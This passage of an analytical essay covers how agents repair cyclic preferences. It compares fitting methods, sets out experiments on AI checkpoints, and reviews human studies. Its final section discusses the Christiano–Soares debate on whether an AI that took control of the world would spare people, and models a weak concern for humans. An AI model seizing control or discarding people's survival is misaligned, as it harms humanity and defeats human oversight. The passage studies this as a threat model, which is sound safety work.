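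The researcher would first measure every pair in many small sets of options, showing each pair in both orders. They would then fit each method to these early choices and record which preferences it reverses. Sets on which the methods agree are of little use, so most of the effort should go into cycles like those of the three-option and four-option agents. Finally, the researcher would measure the later version of the agent on the same pairs and score the predictions.

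Scoring only the pairs that changed would favor methods that predict many reversals. Suppose an agent has 100 cycles with the example's choice probabilities and repairs each one by reversing its preference for C over A. Kemeny's rule and least squares both predict all 100 changes, but least squares also predicts 100 reversals of B over C that never happen, which a fair score has to count as errors.

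Sharpening predicts no reversals, so it needs a different check. If sharpening alone explains the changes, a graph of the later log-odds against the earlier ones should be a straight line through zero with a slope above 1. Takeover by one ordering predicts that many preferences will change together, including some that were never in a cycle.

Noise is a serious problem because it makes weak preferences seem to reverse even when an agent hasn't changed. If an agent picks tea over coffee 55% of the time and a researcher runs two separate sets of 20 trials, one set will have a tea majority and the other a coffee majority about 29% of the time. Kemeny's rule predicts that weak preferences will reverse, so this noise makes it look more accurate than it is. Selecting cycles after the first measurement adds to the problem, because some of them arose by chance and will disappear when measured again.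 The researcher should therefore measure the unchanged agent twice to see how much apparent repair noise produces.

An agent could also reverse its weakest preferences by chance, but a moderate number of repaired cycles is enough to make that explanation unlikely. If an agent repairs each three-way cycle by reversing one preference at random, it picks the weakest one a third of the time. Over 30 cycles, it would pick the weakest 20 or more times in only about one in 5,000 experiments.

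The cause of the change also matters. Between two checkpoints, developers may have trained the model on human judgments, which can replace its preferences with those of the raters. If they instead train it directly for consistency, and remove cycles from the training data by deleting the weakest preferences, the model will appear to confirm Kemeny's rule because they trained it to follow that rule. It would be better to reward the model for being consistent without telling it which ordering to adopt.

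### What people do when they see their own cycles

Early experiments on people gave conflicting results, and *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several of them. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon spent about half an hour discussing five principles of decision theory with business executives. Most of their choices obeyed the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. In 1969, Tversky found that undergraduates often chose intransitively but endorsed transitivity when they learned what they had done.

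Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied a different principle, independence, which people violate in the Allais paradox. In one experiment, subjects read arguments for and against independence before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, even though most obeyed the principle in the Allais problem. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, few people revised their choices after Slovic and Tversky explained the violations. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 paper, counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that try to find out whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose.

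The results for transitivity are more favorable. In the laboratory experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, 83% of the 110 subjects wanted the transitivity rule to make choices for them, and 43% of those subjects then violated it in their own lottery choices, producing 41 conflicts. In 66% of these conflicts, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 5% and changed neither in 17%. In the other 12%, they either changed both or made changes that were still inconsistent. The 66% is well above the 47% for all six rules together, although 41 conflicts are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

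Subjects were selective about which rules they followed. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed rule, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only 11% of subjects chose it. When those subjects' lottery choices conflicted with the rule, they gave up the rule half the time and never changed their choices to fit it.

Effort seems to affect whether people repair conflicts at all. In a version where subjects paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. This fits the condition that people must think an inconsistency is worth fixing before they repair it.

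Careful thinkers weren't especially likely to follow the rules either. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment on independence and gave subjects a test that rewards reflection over quick answers. Subjects with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%, while those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. This suggests that more thought can lead people to reject a rule as well as to follow it.

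Benjamin and colleagues studied more cycles. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later to do it again. Each student compared every pair of five investment plans in each of three presentations of the plans. A program looked for groups of three, four or five plans that the student's choices didn't put in a consistent order. The researchers then asked the student to rank the plans in each group, or tick a box if they didn't want to.

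The students who came twice ranked the plans in 72.9% of 591 such cases. They also resolved 46.0% of their other inconsistencies, such as choosing differently when the same gamble appeared in a different form. To check whether the invitation to revise was itself causing changes, the experimenters also asked students to reconsider already consistent choices. The students made these inconsistent only 1.9% of the time.

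When students refused to rank the plans, their most common reason was not knowing what they preferred (45.6%). Only 15.0% of refusals came from students who found the plans equally good. Methods that turn every cycle into indifference would therefore misdescribe most of these cases.

The repairs lasted only in part. Each student could have up to three cyclic groups, one per presentation. The average fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, but it was back at 0.8 when the students returned. Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether students settled on the same preferences both times. Their initial choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time and their final choices 72.2%. That is a small improvement, and many of the repaired orderings were evidently not stable. (Most students saw different sums of money in the second session, but agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7% among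 those who saw the same ones.)

Neither experiment directly tests which preference in a cycle people change. One online participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had switched all of them. This fits Kemeny's rule if hard choices are the ones closest to an even split, but it is one person's comment, and it concerns independence rather than transitivity. The Cornell students made each choice only once per presentation before reconsidering, so there are no good estimates of how firm their preferences were.

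The evidence for sharpening is better. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each student has an attitude to risk and makes random errors. The variance of the errors fell by about 70% from the first choices to the end of the second session, while the average attitude to risk showed no clear change. If the errors are normally distributed, a fall of that size multiplies the z-score of each choice probability by about 1.8, which moves the probability further from 0.5. A probability of 0.60 would become 0.68, and 0.90 would become 0.99.

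This can also explain why students chose risky plans more often after reconsidering. If most of them preferred the risky plans all along, smaller errors would let them choose those plans more reliably. But the model assumes that every student has a consistent attitude to risk, so it counts every cycle as error and can't show whether some students had cyclic preferences that they had to reverse.

Benjamin and colleagues tested one prediction about which of two conflicting choices people keep. The students showed no tendency to settle on the choice they made in the simplest presentation of a gamble. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect people to keep the choice they made when the gamble was easiest to understand.

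One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently at the same decision point depending on whether they had passed up a safe investment to get there. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps they cared about what they had passed up, in which case removing the inconsistency would remove something that mattered to them.

In all these experiments, someone else found the inconsistency and pointed it out. The results suggest that people often want to remove cycles once they know about them, but an AI system acting alone would have to find its cycles first.

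### Would a weak concern for people survive?

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued online about whether an AI system that took control of the world would leave people alive. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, but he objected to treating this as nearly certain. He argued that people spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker creatures, while an AI system might need to spend only a trillionth of its resources to spare us. He also thought that messy preferences with many parts are more likely to include some kindness, and that a tiny amount of kindness is too small a disadvantage for selection to remove it.

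Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if a system spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thought most of the many ways to care about weak agents would not keep us around. A system could act on what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or what they would want after careful reflection, and these can lead to very different futures. He also warned that a system won't spend even a millionth of its resources on something if a slightly better use is available. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares used the example of horses, which lost their economic use but are still around because some people like them. An AI system would have to like having people around more than whatever it could build from the same materials.

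The fitting methods are relevant to this dispute only if the concern is part of an inconsistency. A system that always leaves people a trillionth of its resources, and never more, can have perfectly consistent preferences. Its concern is small in value but completely reliable, like a preference for $101 over $100. No money pump can exploit it, and pressure toward consistency gives the system no reason to drop it. Competition might still remove the concern, or the system might find a better use for the resources, as Soares describes. If it prefers sparing people to building factories but prefers building telescopes to both, it will build telescopes, and its preferences will still be consistent.

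Suppose the concern for sparing people conflicts with other preferences. The system chooses sparing people over building factories 55% of the time, factories over telescopes 90% of the time, and telescopes over sparing people 90% of the time. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and least squares all reverse the 55% preference and rank sparing people last. Sharpening would strengthen that preference but leave the cycle in place.

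A weak concern does better under Kemeny's rule when several weak preferences support it. In the earlier example with seven options, let H be a plan that spares people. The agent weakly prefers H to each of the five Ys, but strongly prefers X to H and each Y to X. The table compares this case with the two simpler ones.

| Preference for sparing people | Kemeny | Ranked pairs | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
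| 0.55, outside any cycle | kept | kept | kept unless other comparisons outweigh it |
| 0.55, in a cycle with two 0.90 preferences | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| Five of 0.60, sharing a 0.90 preference | all kept, H first | all reversed, H last | all reversed, H next to last |

The result in the last row is fragile, because Kemeny's rule puts H first only if the researcher lists the Ys separately. A forecast about whether people survive shouldn't depend on how many versions of the alternatives the researcher lists.

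The concern might also belong to just one of several orderings that the system switches between. If a different ordering takes over, the concern disappears, however strong it was before. But the parts of the system with these orderings might bargain instead of taking turns. Christiano suggested thinking of an agent's kindness as the share of kind members in an economy of smaller agents. A part with a millionth of the influence might then get about a millionth of the resources, which could be enough to spare people. None of the methods models this bargaining, because each produces one ranking or set of scores rather than a division of resources.

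If the system never repairs its preferences and keeps choosing at random, a weak concern for people gives them very little protection. Suppose it faces the decision ten times, spares people with probability 0.55 each time, and can't undo a decision to destroy them. People survive all ten decisions in about one case in 400. If sharpening by a factor of 20 raises the probability to 0.98, they survive about 84% of the time.
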